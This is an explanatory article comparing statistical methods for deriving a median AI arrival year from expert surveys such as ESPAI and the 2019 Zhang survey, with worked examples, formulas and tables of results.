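# Estimating a median AI arrival year from expert surveys: the methods compared and what their agreement shows

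## What do the surveys ask, and what is a median arrival year?

In AI timeline surveys, specialists estimate when machines will be able to do all, or nearly all, of the work people do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 such surveys, the earliest from 1972. Answers differ enormously, so analysts usually condense them into a median arrival year, the year by which the pooled forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. A widely reported median is 2047, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) derived from the answers of 1,714 researchers in October 2023.

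Each person in that group gave three numbers, which the analysts turned into a curve. They then combined the curves and found the year in which the combined curve crossed 50%. That year was 2047, though nobody need have given it as an answer. There is more than one reasonable way to do this calculation. Zhang and colleagues compared two of them on their own data from 2019 and found the 50% years "remarkably close", although one curve was steeper than the other. How reassuring that agreement is depends partly on what the respondents were asked.

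### Who answered

Most of the data come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of human-level AI, ran it with various co-authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A different team, including two people who had worked on the 2016 survey, ran the 2019 survey and reused much of the 2016 questionnaire. In all five surveys, the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. These were two conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, until 2023, when AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal.

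*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the mailing figures for 2023. AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The sample figures below for that round come from a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

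| Fieldwork | Invited | Replies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors from NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 (21%) | Grace and colleagues |
| September–October 2019, with a corrected version in March 2020 | 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 524 (20%), of which 296 entered the forecasting analysis | Zhang and colleagues |
| June–August 2022 | Authors from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | Grace and colleagues |
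| October 2023 | 20,066 email addresses of authors from six venues | 2,778 (15% of working addresses) | AI Impacts |
| December 2024 | 19,874 email addresses of authors from six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 entered the analysis | Portfolio |

Of the 524 people who replied to the 2019 survey, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, 12 gave lower probabilities for later years, and 2 entered text instead of a number. Of the remaining 296, 289 supplied the main forecast. Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers, which gave them a small panel.

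In the ESPAI rounds, the number of answers behind a headline year is smaller than the number of respondents by design. To fit more questions into a short questionnaire, the organisers send most questions to a random fraction of the sample. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question behind the 2047 figure and 774 answered a related question about occupations. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a normal question answered it, correcting some readers' belief that the smaller counts came from respondents skipping questions.

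It is harder to tell whether the people who replied resemble those who did not. The organisers kept the invitations vague (in 2023 the stated topic was "the future of AI progress") and offered everyone $50, so that the decision to take part would depend less on strong opinions about AI. Even so, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply. They tended to expect human-level machines earlier, so a balanced sample would presumably have given a somewhat earlier date. For the 2024 round, Portfolio repeats the survey authors' caution that staff of the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its addresses.

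### What counts as arrival

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury, to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A forecast of HLMI by 2047 therefore means that machines *could* do all the other tasks by then, though most people might still be going to work.

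Zhang and colleagues gave their main 2019 sample a different definition, also abbreviated HLMI. They defined "human-level machine intelligence" as existing when machines can collectively perform over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. They took "tasks" to mean the entries in O*NET, a standard database of what current occupations involve. This definition allows machines to fall short on up to a tenth of tasks and no longer mentions cost. It seems easier to meet, so one would expect earlier dates, other things being equal. Only the 49 panel members answered the 2016 wording again, so a comparison of the full 2016 and 2019 samples mixes changes in respondents, survey date and definition.

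The surveys also ask about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The lead-up differs from that of the HLMI question. In 2023, respondents first estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The FAOL question also doesn't tell respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although, as Grace and colleagues point out in their report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the two should arrive at nearly the same time if an occupation is just a bundle of tasks.

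### Two ways to ask for a date

For every event, the organisers ask about timing in one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents give a probability for each of three horizons. For HLMI, these were 10, 20 and 40 years in 2023, and 10, 20 and 50 for the main 2019 sample. (Sources differ on 2016. The original paper gives 10, 25 and 50 years for its fixed-years questions in general, but Zhang and colleagues, who repeated the HLMI question for their panel, give 10, 20 and 40.) In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. ESPAI respondents get one format at random and keep it for the whole questionnaire, to avoid confusion.

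Suppose a researcher answers the HLMI question in 2023. In the fixed-probabilities format, she writes 8, 25 and 60 years, which means a 10% probability by 2031, 50% by 2048 and 90% by 2083. In the fixed-years format, she might have written 15%, 40% and 75% for 2033, 2043 and 2063. On a chart of probability against calendar year, all six points rise steadily and could lie on one smooth curve.

That curve is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the event has happened *by* each year. It can flatten but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The 2019 team therefore excluded the 12 respondents whose probabilities went down. Grace and colleagues describe both formats as sampling different points from the same CDF, which makes them logically equivalent. Unlike the imagined researcher, whose answers are consistent across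 the two formats, groups of real respondents give later dates in the fixed-years format.

### From three points to a curve

Three points leave much of the imagined researcher's probability curve undetermined. In the fixed-years format, she gives 40% for 2043 and 75% for 2063. Any curve that rises from one point to the other fits her answers, so her 50% year could fall anywhere in those twenty years. In the fixed-probabilities format, she states her 50% year directly, but her probability for 2040 could be anything from 10% to 50%.

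The problem is worse when a respondent's answers never reach 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw 2023 answers. Among people who answered the FAOL question in the fixed-years format, the median answer for the longest horizon, 50 years, was a 10% chance. At least half of that group therefore gave no more than 10%, and any 50% year assigned to them is extrapolated from a curve that an analyst fitted afterwards and the respondents never saw.

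Analysts draw the curve because they usually want more than the answers to one question in one format. They may need a probability for a year that wasn't in any question. They also need to combine the two halves of the sample, and they can't merge a list of probabilities with a list of dates until both are in the same form. Finally, they want to compare one survey with the next, but even an identically worded question can refer to different calendar years. A horizon of 20 years meant 2036 in the first ESPAI round and 2043 in the third. When only one question in one format is at issue, Adamczewski thinks it may be better to look at the raw answers.

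Zhang and colleagues add that a full curve helps in scoring forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave a high probability that something would happen by 7 July 2020, and it happened on 14 July. Judged on that one date, the forecast looks bad, though most people would call it nearly right. A full curve has a value for 14 July as well, so the score can reflect how close the forecast was.

### Three different medians

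When an analysis uses curves as well as answers, "median" can refer to at least three quantities, and writers do not always say which they mean.

The *raw median* is the middle answer to the 50% question, calculated without fitting a curve. For HLMI in 2023 it was 20 years, or 2043. Only respondents given the fixed-probabilities format answered that question, so the raw median leaves out half the sample.

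The *median respondent's 50% year* uses every respondent. An analyst draws a curve for each person, finds the year in which it crosses 50%, sorts those years and picks the middle one. The "median respondent" for the 50% year may be a different person from the one for the 10% year. Adamczewski warns that even "the median expert thinks" is a big simplification, because no expert directly answered questions about the years that analysts later read off the curve.

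To find the *50% point of a combined curve*, the analyst works in the opposite order, first merging everyone's curves into one and then finding the year in which it crosses 50%. The 2047 figure was calculated this way, as were the "median estimates" in the 2017 paper, which merged the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities year by year. Press reports tend to blur the distinction. Portfolio, for instance, introduces the newest HLMI date by saying that respondents had to estimate the year in which the probability reaches 50%, but only respondents in the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI get that question.

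Three invented respondents are enough to pull these apart:

| | Own 50% year | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 years away | 60% | 75% |
| B | 20 years away | 50% | 70% |
| C | 100 years away | 1% | 5% |
| Average | 45 years away | 37% | 50% |

The median respondent is B, whose 50% year is 20 years away. If all three had answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the raw median would also be 20 years. But the averaged curve reaches only 37% after 20 years, because C's answers lower the average, and it doesn't reach 50% until year 30. The median for the same three people is therefore 20 or 30 years depending on the method, and both figures are calculated correctly.

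### Why not average the years?

The bottom row of that table gives another candidate, 45 years, the plain average of the three 50% years. It doesn't match anyone's view very well, and a plain average fits real survey answers far worse.

In Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 data, the median answer to the 50% question for HLMI was 20 years, and 85% of respondents answered 50 years or less. The mean was 1,310 years, which would put HLMI's arrival in 3333. For the 90% question, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. For FAOL, the median answer to the 50% question was 70 years and the mean was roughly 784,000.

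These means are almost useless as a guide to what the typical respondent thinks. An answer in years cannot be negative, but it has no upper limit, and the text box accepts any number. About 860 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format, so one person who typed a million would raise the mean by more than a thousand years. A huge number may be a sensible answer if the respondent believes the event will probably never happen and the form has no box for "never". Taken literally, that belief corresponds to an infinite number of years, and one infinite answer would make the mean infinite.

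One extreme answer barely affects the median. If C's 50% year moves from 100 to 1,000 years away, the average of the three rises from 45 to 345 years, while the median stays at 20. Averaging probabilities is also fairly resistant to extreme answers. C's probability at year 30 can fall only from 5% to zero, which lowers the averaged curve there from 50% to about 48%. With 860 respondents, no single person can move the averaged probability in any year by more than about an eighth of a percentage point.

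## How is one year computed from hundreds of answers?

The 2023 ESPAI first repaired or discarded unusable answers, then fitted curves and merged them. Other surveys follow much the same order, but differ mainly in the formula they use to merge the curves.

### Cleaning the answers

Some answers only need converting to the expected format. In the 2023 survey, a few people typed a calendar year such as 2033 where the form asked for a number of years, so Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 from entries between 2000 and 3000. They also changed "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20.

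Other answers cannot be corrected. In the same survey, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the horizon lengthened, and the analysts deleted their answers to those questions. For these participants, they also deleted any set of three probabilities that added up to 100%, which affected seven people. Presumably those seven were dividing 100% among three periods instead of giving a running total. An answer of 20%, 30% and 50% rises with the horizon and would pass an automatic check, but a person who meant it as three shares believes the event is certain within the longest horizon.

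Researchers differ in how they treat the answer "never". When a respondent wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years, and they report that the exact size of this stand-in made no difference to their results. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people attending three AI conferences in 2018 when machines could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. They read any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and dropped it from the analysis of that question. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer, and all 15 did so for both of the 99% scenarios. Dropping these answers means that the combined forecast describes only respondents who think the event will happen at some point, so it will tend to give earlier dates than a forecast that includes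 the sceptics.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

To turn a respondent's three answers into a CDF, the 2016, 2019 and 2023 teams and Gruetzemacher and colleagues all used the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs smoothly towards 100%. Its formula is

$$F(t;k,\theta)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $t$ is the number of years since the survey, $k$ is the shape, $\theta$ is the scale, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. The scale stretches the time axis, so doubling it doubles every date. The shape controls how the probability builds up. With a shape of 1 the formula reduces to $1-e^{-t/\theta}$, the exponential curve, which describes an event that is equally likely to happen in any coming year provided it hasn't happened yet. With a larger shape, the curve stays near zero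 for a while and then climbs more steeply.

For each respondent, the analysts look for the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three answers. They measure closeness by the sum of squared errors,

$$L(k,\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j-F(t_j;k,\theta)\bigr)^2$$

where $p_j$ is the respondent's probability for time $t_j$. Zhang and colleagues left the search to a standard optimisation routine in the statistics language R, which keeps adjusting the two numbers until the loss stops falling.

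A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 15 closely fits the answers of the imagined researcher who said 8, 25 and 60 years. It gives 10.0% after 8 years, 49.6% after 25 and 90.8% after 60, very close to the 10%, 50% and 90% she was asked about. Other answers may fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally be made to pass through two points, but then it can't be adjusted to match the third.

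Suppose another respondent writes 20 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance, and "never" for a 90% chance. The 2023 cleaning rule changes her third answer to 100,000,000 years. Any gamma curve that comes near her first two answers reaches 100% long before then, so its error on the third answer is always 0.1. The total error is therefore smallest when the curve matches her first two answers exactly. That curve reaches 90% after about 100 years, even though she said the probability would never get that high. A stand-in of a billion years would have produced the same curve, which suggests one reason why the size of the stand-in hardly matters.

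Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation. A gamma curve always ends at 100%, and some respondents may think HLMI will never arrive.

Adamczewski objects to the loss as well as to the curve. Squared error treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, though moving from 99% to 94% multiplies the implied chance of failure by six. He prefers the log loss,

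$$L_{\log}(k,\theta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl[p_j\log\hat p_j+(1-p_j)\log(1-\hat p_j)\bigr]$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the fitted probability, $F(t_j;k,\theta)$. This loss grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty at a point where the respondent expressed doubt. He also tried curves built by interpolation, which pass through all three answers. Neither change did much to the combined 2023 forecast, so the choice of fitting procedure matters more for what the analysts attribute to one person than for the headline year.

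### Averaging the probabilities

We can see what the merging formulas do by applying them to Panel A, three hypothetical experts with exponential curves whose 50% years are 10, 30 and 100 years away. Their scales are about 14.4, 43.3 and 144.3 years, and their probabilities after $t$ years are $1-2^{-t/10}$, $1-2^{-t/30}$ and $1-2^{-t/100}$.

The *mean-probabilities method* averages these values separately for each year:

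$$F_{\text{mean}}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of respondents and $F_i$ is the curve of respondent $i$. At 28 years, the curves of the three experts in Panel A reach about 86%, 48% and 18%. Their average is just over 50%, so the panel's median arrival year by this method is about 28 years from now.

Grace and colleagues used this method for the 2016 survey and called the result a "mixture" distribution. If we draw a respondent at random, then draw an arrival date at random from that person's curve, the chance that the date falls within $t$ years is $F_{\text{mean}}(t)$. The forecast therefore includes both each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. The method is known as the linear opinion pool in the general literature on combining forecasts, where it is probably the most popular method.

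In 2016 the team also had two question formats to merge. Finding no clear guidance on which one led to better predictions, they computed a combined curve for each format and averaged the two curves:

$$F_{\text{combined}}(t)=\tfrac12F_{\text{years}}(t)+\tfrac12F_{\text{probabilities}}(t)$$

The 2023 analysis also gave the formats equal weight. The last step is to solve $F_{\text{combined}}(t)=0.5$ for $t$ and add the result to the survey date. In 2016 the solution was 45 years, which gave 2061. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports 18 years, which gives 2042.

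Charts of these curves usually include a shaded band. Grace and colleagues produced theirs by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of respondents from the old one, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recomputed the combined curve. After 10,000 repetitions, they shaded the range that contained the middle 95% of the results for each year. The band shows how much the average might have differed if the survey had reached other people from the same population. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of individual opinions, which is much wider. The band narrows as the sample grows, even if respondents agree no more than before.

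### Averaging the years instead

One could also average in the other direction. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe the mean-probabilities method as vertical, because on a chart it averages the heights of the curves above each year. The horizontal alternative starts from a probability, finds the year in which each respondent's curve reaches it, and averages those years:

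$$F_{\text{horizontal}}^{-1}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$$

Here $F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the time at which respondent $i$ reaches probability $\alpha$.

The two directions of averaging can produce quite different forecasts. Taylor and Meng take two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, centred on −0.15 and 0.15. Averaging vertically keeps both humps, so the combined forecast treats the middle as relatively unlikely. Averaging horizontally produces one bell centred on zero, a value neither forecaster considered most likely. The choice depends on whether the disagreement itself is informative. If the forecasters hold rival theories and one of them is right, a single hump in the middle is an odd summary of their views.

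For Panel A, the horizontal average at 50% is 47 years, the mean of 10, 30 and 100. The method fails on real timeline answers because a few enormous numbers dominate the average. Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of years, which would reduce the effect of such numbers (it gives 31 years for Panel A), but he found that it had numerical and conceptual problems. The median was the only way of combining years that he could apply.

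### The pointwise median

The *pointwise median* replaces the average at each year with the middle value:

$$F_{\text{med}}(t)=\operatorname{median}\{F_1(t),\ldots,F_n(t)\}$$

In Panel A, the experts' curves never cross, so the 30-year expert is in the middle at every date. The combined curve is that expert's curve, and the arrival-year median is 30 years.

Hora and colleagues proposed this method in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) as an alternative to simple averaging when several experts judge the same quantity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues brought it to AI timelines in their 2018 survey. They fitted gamma curves by least squares, as the 2016 team had done, but then took medians. They said this method had advantages over the more common practice of combining quantiles (the years at which the curves reach a given probability).

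Adamczewski also chose the pointwise median when he reanalysed the 2023 data. He was quite uncertain which method was best and picked this one "merely because it has the convenient property" of giving the same curve whether the median is taken vertically or horizontally. In his table of recommendations, he rated his confidence that the switch was an improvement as "very low". He believed the property was probably a theorem, but he had not written or found a proof and invited readers to send him one.

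Taylor and Meng credit Hora and colleagues with showing that taking the median probability for each year (the pointwise median) gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. This can be seen for an odd number of steadily rising curves, such as those of 101 respondents. The pointwise median reaches 50% as soon as 51 of the curves have. This happens at the 51st earliest of the respondents' 50% years, which is the median of those years. The same holds for every other percentage, so the two curves coincide everywhere.

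With an even number of respondents, the usual median averages the two middle values, so combining vertically and combining horizontally can give different results. If Panel A consisted only of the 10-year and 30-year experts, combining vertically would give about 17 years and combining horizontally would give 20. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle values will usually be so close together that the difference is negligible.

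The pointwise-median curve reaches 50% at the median of respondents' 50% years, so for this method two of the three medians distinguished earlier are the same number.

### The median of the parameters

Zhang and colleagues took their medians at an earlier stage. Every respondent in the 2019 survey had a fitted shape and a fitted scale. The *median-parameters method* finds the middle shape, separately finds the middle scale, and draws the one gamma curve that these two numbers define:

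$$F_{\text{par}}(t)=F\bigl(t;\operatorname{median}(k_1,\ldots,k_n),\operatorname{median}(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_n)\bigr)$$

All three curves in Panel A have a shape of 1, and their middle scale is 43.3. These values give the 30-year expert's curve, so the median is again 30 years.

This departed from the team's pre-analysis plan, which had specified the mean-probabilities method. A pre-analysis plan is a public document in which researchers commit to an analysis so that they can't pick whichever one gives attractive results. Zhang and colleagues disclosed the change, ran the planned analysis as a check, and plotted both curves, which removes most of the worry that they chose the new method for its results.

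They justified the switch by citing evidence that the new method produces more accurate forecasts and by noting that it is simpler to compute. They also considered it less sensitive to outliers. If Panel A's 100-year expert moves to 1,000 years, the mean-probabilities median rises from 28 years to 36, but the median-parameters answer and the pointwise median both stay at 30. Finally, they argued that averages of probabilities tend to be compressed towards the centre. A probability can't go below 0% or above 100%, so when people who should be nearly certain make errors, most of the errors are towards the centre, and the average comes out too cautious.

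Unlike the other methods, median parameters takes the median of the shape and the median of the scale separately, as if the two were unrelated. The median shape may come from one respondent and the median scale from another, in which case the final curve doesn't match any respondent's.

### Averaging the odds

A well-known argument against averaging probabilities at all is that the average barely changes when an extreme answer becomes more extreme. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%. If the lower forecast is ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%.

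A commonly recommended alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. The method multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the $n$th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$G(t)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\right)^{1/n},\qquad F_{\text{odds}}(t)=\frac{G(t)}{1+G(t)}$$

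This gives about 3.2% for the first pair and about 1.0% for the second, so the more extreme forecast pulls the result down. The method gives a 50% point of about 27 years for Panel A.

The formula fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero, so a single respondent can force the combined probability to 0% no matter what hundreds of others answer. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%. If a sample contains both, the result is undefined.

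This is a practical problem because such answers are common. In the fixed-years half of the 2023 sample, at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI no chance of arriving within ten years, and at least half gave FAOL no chance. Even if a respondent never wrote 0% or 100%, their fitted curve may come so close to one of them that a computer rounds it to that value. A computer can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but it stores one minus that number as exactly 1. Extreme confidence that HLMI will have arrived can therefore be rounded to certainty in cases where equally extreme doubt isn't.

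The usual repair is to cap the answers, which statisticians call winsorizing. An analyst might replace everything below 1% with 1% and everything above 99% with 99%. The calculation then runs, but the cap may decide the outcome. Suppose half the respondents say 0% and the other half say 50%:

| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

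Nothing about the respondents changes from row to row, so Adamczewski considered the capped version unsuitable for a headline result, though he used it for exploration. He found that a cap at roughly 10% and 90% reproduced the ordinary average of probabilities in the 2023 data fairly well. In this invented example the match is exact, since the plain average is also 25%. He regards that cap as severe because half the sample had been asked about the 10% and 90% levels, and it would be strange to ask for those probabilities and then distrust anything more extreme.

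How serious an objection this is to plain averaging depends on what respondents mean by 0%, which can't be determined from the survey form. A respondent who has thought hard and puts the chance at one in a million has given information that an average mostly discards. But if 0 was just shorthand for "very unlikely", it would be absurd to let that answer override everyone else's.

### Smoothing the raw answers

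All of the formulas so far start from individual curves. LOESS, short for locally estimated scatterplot smoothing, does without them. Put every answer from every respondent on one chart as a dot, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. To estimate the probability at some year $t_0$, fit a short line to the dots, counting those near $t_0$ heavily and those further away less or not at all:

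$$\min_{a,b}\sum_{j}w\!\left(\frac{t_j-t_0}{h}\right)\bigl(p_j-a-b(t_j-t_0)\bigr)^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight, which shrinks with distance, and $h$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The line's height at $t_0$, $a$, is the estimate for that year. Repeating this along the whole chart gives a curve. Some versions use a slightly bent line.

Grace and colleagues drew a LOESS curve beside their main forecast in the 2016 report. Zhang and colleagues did so again for 2019, because the method doesn't require them to assume a functional form for anyone's forecast. They still had to choose how wide a neighbourhood of points to use for each part of the curve. A narrow neighbourhood makes the curve bend towards every cluster of points, while a wide one smooths out real bends. The 2019 team set the amount of smoothing with a version of the Akaike information criterion, a standard formula that rewards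 a close fit and penalises complexity.

LOESS doesn't rely on the gamma assumption, so it is a good way to check that assumption. It is less suitable as a forecast, because it doesn't take into account which three dots came from the same person, and nothing stops its curve from dipping or leaving the range between 0% and 100%. It is also a kind of local average of probabilities, so it should behave more like the mean-probabilities method than like either of the medians. Panel A can't be used to test this because it consists of complete curves, not scattered answers that need smoothing.

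### Where the formulas agree and part

For the other formulas, Panel A gives these results, in years from the survey:

| Method | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probabilities | 3.3 | 28 | 181 |
| Pointwise median | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Median parameters | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6 | 27 | 77 |
| Mean of years | 7.1 | 47 | 155 |

The methods give 50% points within about three years of one another, excluding the mean of years, which nobody uses for these surveys. The 90% points range from 77 to 181 years. The choice of method therefore matters little for the median, but it can more than double the estimate of when the panel is nearly sure of arrival.

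One expert causes the long wait under mean probabilities. After 100 years, two of the three experts are at 99.9% and 90%, but the third has only reached 50%, so the average is 80%. From there, the combined curve can rise only about as fast as the slowest expert's. The 10-year expert raises the average early, so the combined curve reaches 10% sooner than the middle expert's does.

Panel A is a gentle test, because its experts differ only in scale. In Panel B, the shapes differ as well:

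| Expert | Shape | Scale | Own 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 40 | 28 years away |
| Second | 2 | 10 | 17 years away |
| Third | 8 | 5 | 38 years away |

The first expert thinks the event could come at any time, next year included. The third thinks it is almost impossible for a decade or more and then increasingly likely over the following forty years. Combining the three gives:

| Method | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point |
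|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probabilities | 6.7 | 28 | 62 |
| Pointwise median | 5.3 | 28 | 59 |
| Median parameters | 5.3 | 17 | 39 |

The mean of the probabilities and the pointwise median again reach 50% at nearly the same time. The three experts give probabilities of 50%, 77% and 20% for arrival within 28 years, with a mean of 49% and a median of 50%. This time the curves cross, so the middle value comes from different experts at different dates. The pointwise median's 10% point comes from the second expert, its 50% point from the first and its 90% point from the third.

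The median-parameters method gives 17 years, eleven years earlier than the other two methods. The median of the shapes (1, 2 and 8) is 2, and the median of the scales (40, 10 and 5) is 10. Both values belong to the second expert, who expects the earliest arrival, so the method returns that expert's curve unchanged. The forecast doesn't reflect the later dates expected by the other two experts, even though they are the majority.

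The late forecasts disappear because a late date can come from either parameter. The average arrival time under a gamma curve is the shape multiplied by the scale, which is 40 years for the first expert, 20 for the second and 40 for the third. The first expert's 40 comes from a large scale and the third's from a large shape. Taking the median of each parameter separately discards both of the large values that made these forecasts late.

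The method can also give a year that is much too late. If the second expert is removed, each median is the average of the two remaining values, which makes the shape 4.5 and the scale 22.5. The resulting curve doesn't reach 50% for about 94 years, though the two remaining experts put their own 50% years at 28 and 38. A large survey wouldn't produce an error this large unless there were a wide gap in the middle of its shapes and scales. But an analyst who plans to use median parameters has good reason to plot each respondent's shape against their scale first. If respondents with large shapes tend to have small scales, as in Panel B, the method can miss the middle of the group by years.

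## Do the methods give the same year on real survey data?

The methods largely give the same year for HLMI. When analysts combined the same HLMI answers in two ways and reported both results, the 50% years were three years apart. For narrower events, such as an AI system winning at Atari games or writing a hit song, the same two methods sometimes give years a decade apart, even on answers from the same survey.

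### HLMI in three surveys

The phrase "remarkably close" refers to the 2019 answers, for which Zhang and colleagues got a 50% year of 2060 using median parameters. They plot this curve beside the mean-probabilities and LOESS curves and call the differences in the 50% year small, but they don't give the years for the other two methods. The median-parameters curve is steeper than the other two, so the agreement near 50% doesn't extend to low and high probabilities.

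The 2016 answers allow a more exact comparison, because both years are in print. Grace and colleagues got 2061 by averaging the probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same answers by median parameters, they got 2058. (In a passage on whether the sample was representative, the original report also gives 2057, without saying where that figure comes from.)

Three years is a small difference for a forecast of more than four decades, but the two methods differ much more near the bottom of the curve. Averaging the probabilities gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (by 2025). Using median parameters gives a 2% chance by 2025 and doesn't reach 10% until 2032. The methods therefore differ by a factor of five on how likely researchers thought HLMI was by 2025.

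Even a three-year difference between methods can matter when the question is whether forecasts have moved. Comparing 2061, from the original report on the 2016 survey, with 2060, from the 2019 paper, would suggest that researchers' forecast had moved one year earlier. With median parameters applied to both surveys, the forecast moved two years later, from 2058 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the older answers to make the two dates comparable, and they found no statistically significant difference between the surveys. So neither shift means much here, but a change of method can easily be mistaken for a change of opinion.

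For the 2023 survey, Adamczewski plotted both the mean probabilities and the pointwise median for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). In all six cases, the pointwise median gave lower probabilities than the mean in the early years and higher ones later. He rates the numerical effect of this choice on the merged curve as "high". But he notes in a footnote that when HLMI and FAOL are kept apart, the published method and his own, which also uses different individual curves, yield "very similar results for the median year". His headline year of 2073 is much later than the published 2047 because he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, a decision about what to forecast that has little to do with how to merge curves.

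### Changing the individual curves

All of these comparisons change how the curves are merged, but the earlier step of fitting the gamma curves may be a greater concern. If the gamma assumption shifted every respondent's 50% year in the same direction, several merging methods could agree and all be wrong.

Adamczewski tested this on the 2023 answers. He replaced the gamma curves with Weibull curves (another common family with two adjustable numbers), generalised gamma curves (which have three), and his own interpolated curves. He fitted the conventional families once with squared error and once with log loss. None of these changes had much effect on the merged curve. He says that none of the many other variations he ran showed a dramatic effect of the curve family.

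This is fairly strong evidence, partly because Adamczewski had spent several years developing the interpolated curves, which are proprietary, for this kind of problem. If he had a bias, it was presumably towards finding that they made a difference. He recommended them and was highly confident that they were an improvement, but he rated their effect on the merged curve as minimal.

The result is also somewhat surprising because many of the individual gamma fits are bad. Adamczewski ranked the fits from best to worst and plotted nine examples from the worse half of the fixed-probabilities answers. The fit in the middle of the ranking was acceptable, but further down, the curve tended to match two of the respondent's three points closely and miss the third. In some of the worst cases, it passed exactly through two points and was far from the third. One respondent had put a 90% chance on an event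 within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. He informally estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

When the curve missed an answer in this way, it was always the one for 10% or 90%, never the one for 50%. So a bad fit could badly misrepresent a person's views about early or late arrival and still leave their 50% year roughly unchanged. This partly explains why the choice of curve affects the headline year so little. The explanation applies most clearly to the half of the sample who named a 50% year. In the fixed-years half, where Adamczewski saw similar misfits, there may be no answer near 50% for the curve to match. He also found it odd that the merged curve changed so little at its ends, where the misfits are. His best guess was that most fits were good enough, but he wrote that he still did not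 fully understand it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide a different kind of check. All of their respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities format, so everyone named a 50% year and a raw median can use the whole sample. They published both this raw median and the 50% year from the pointwise median of the fitted gamma curves. These are the results for their five scenarios, in years from 2018. "Narrow" means many separate AI systems do the tasks between them, and "broad" means a single system can do them all.

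| Share of human tasks | Raw median | Pointwise median of fitted curves | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow | 10 | 11.6 | 22 |
| 90%, narrow | 25 | 24.8 | 65 |
| 90%, broad | 32.5 | 33.2 | 61 |
| 99%, narrow | 50 | 50.4 | 78 |
| 99%, broad | 50 | 56.5 | 106 |

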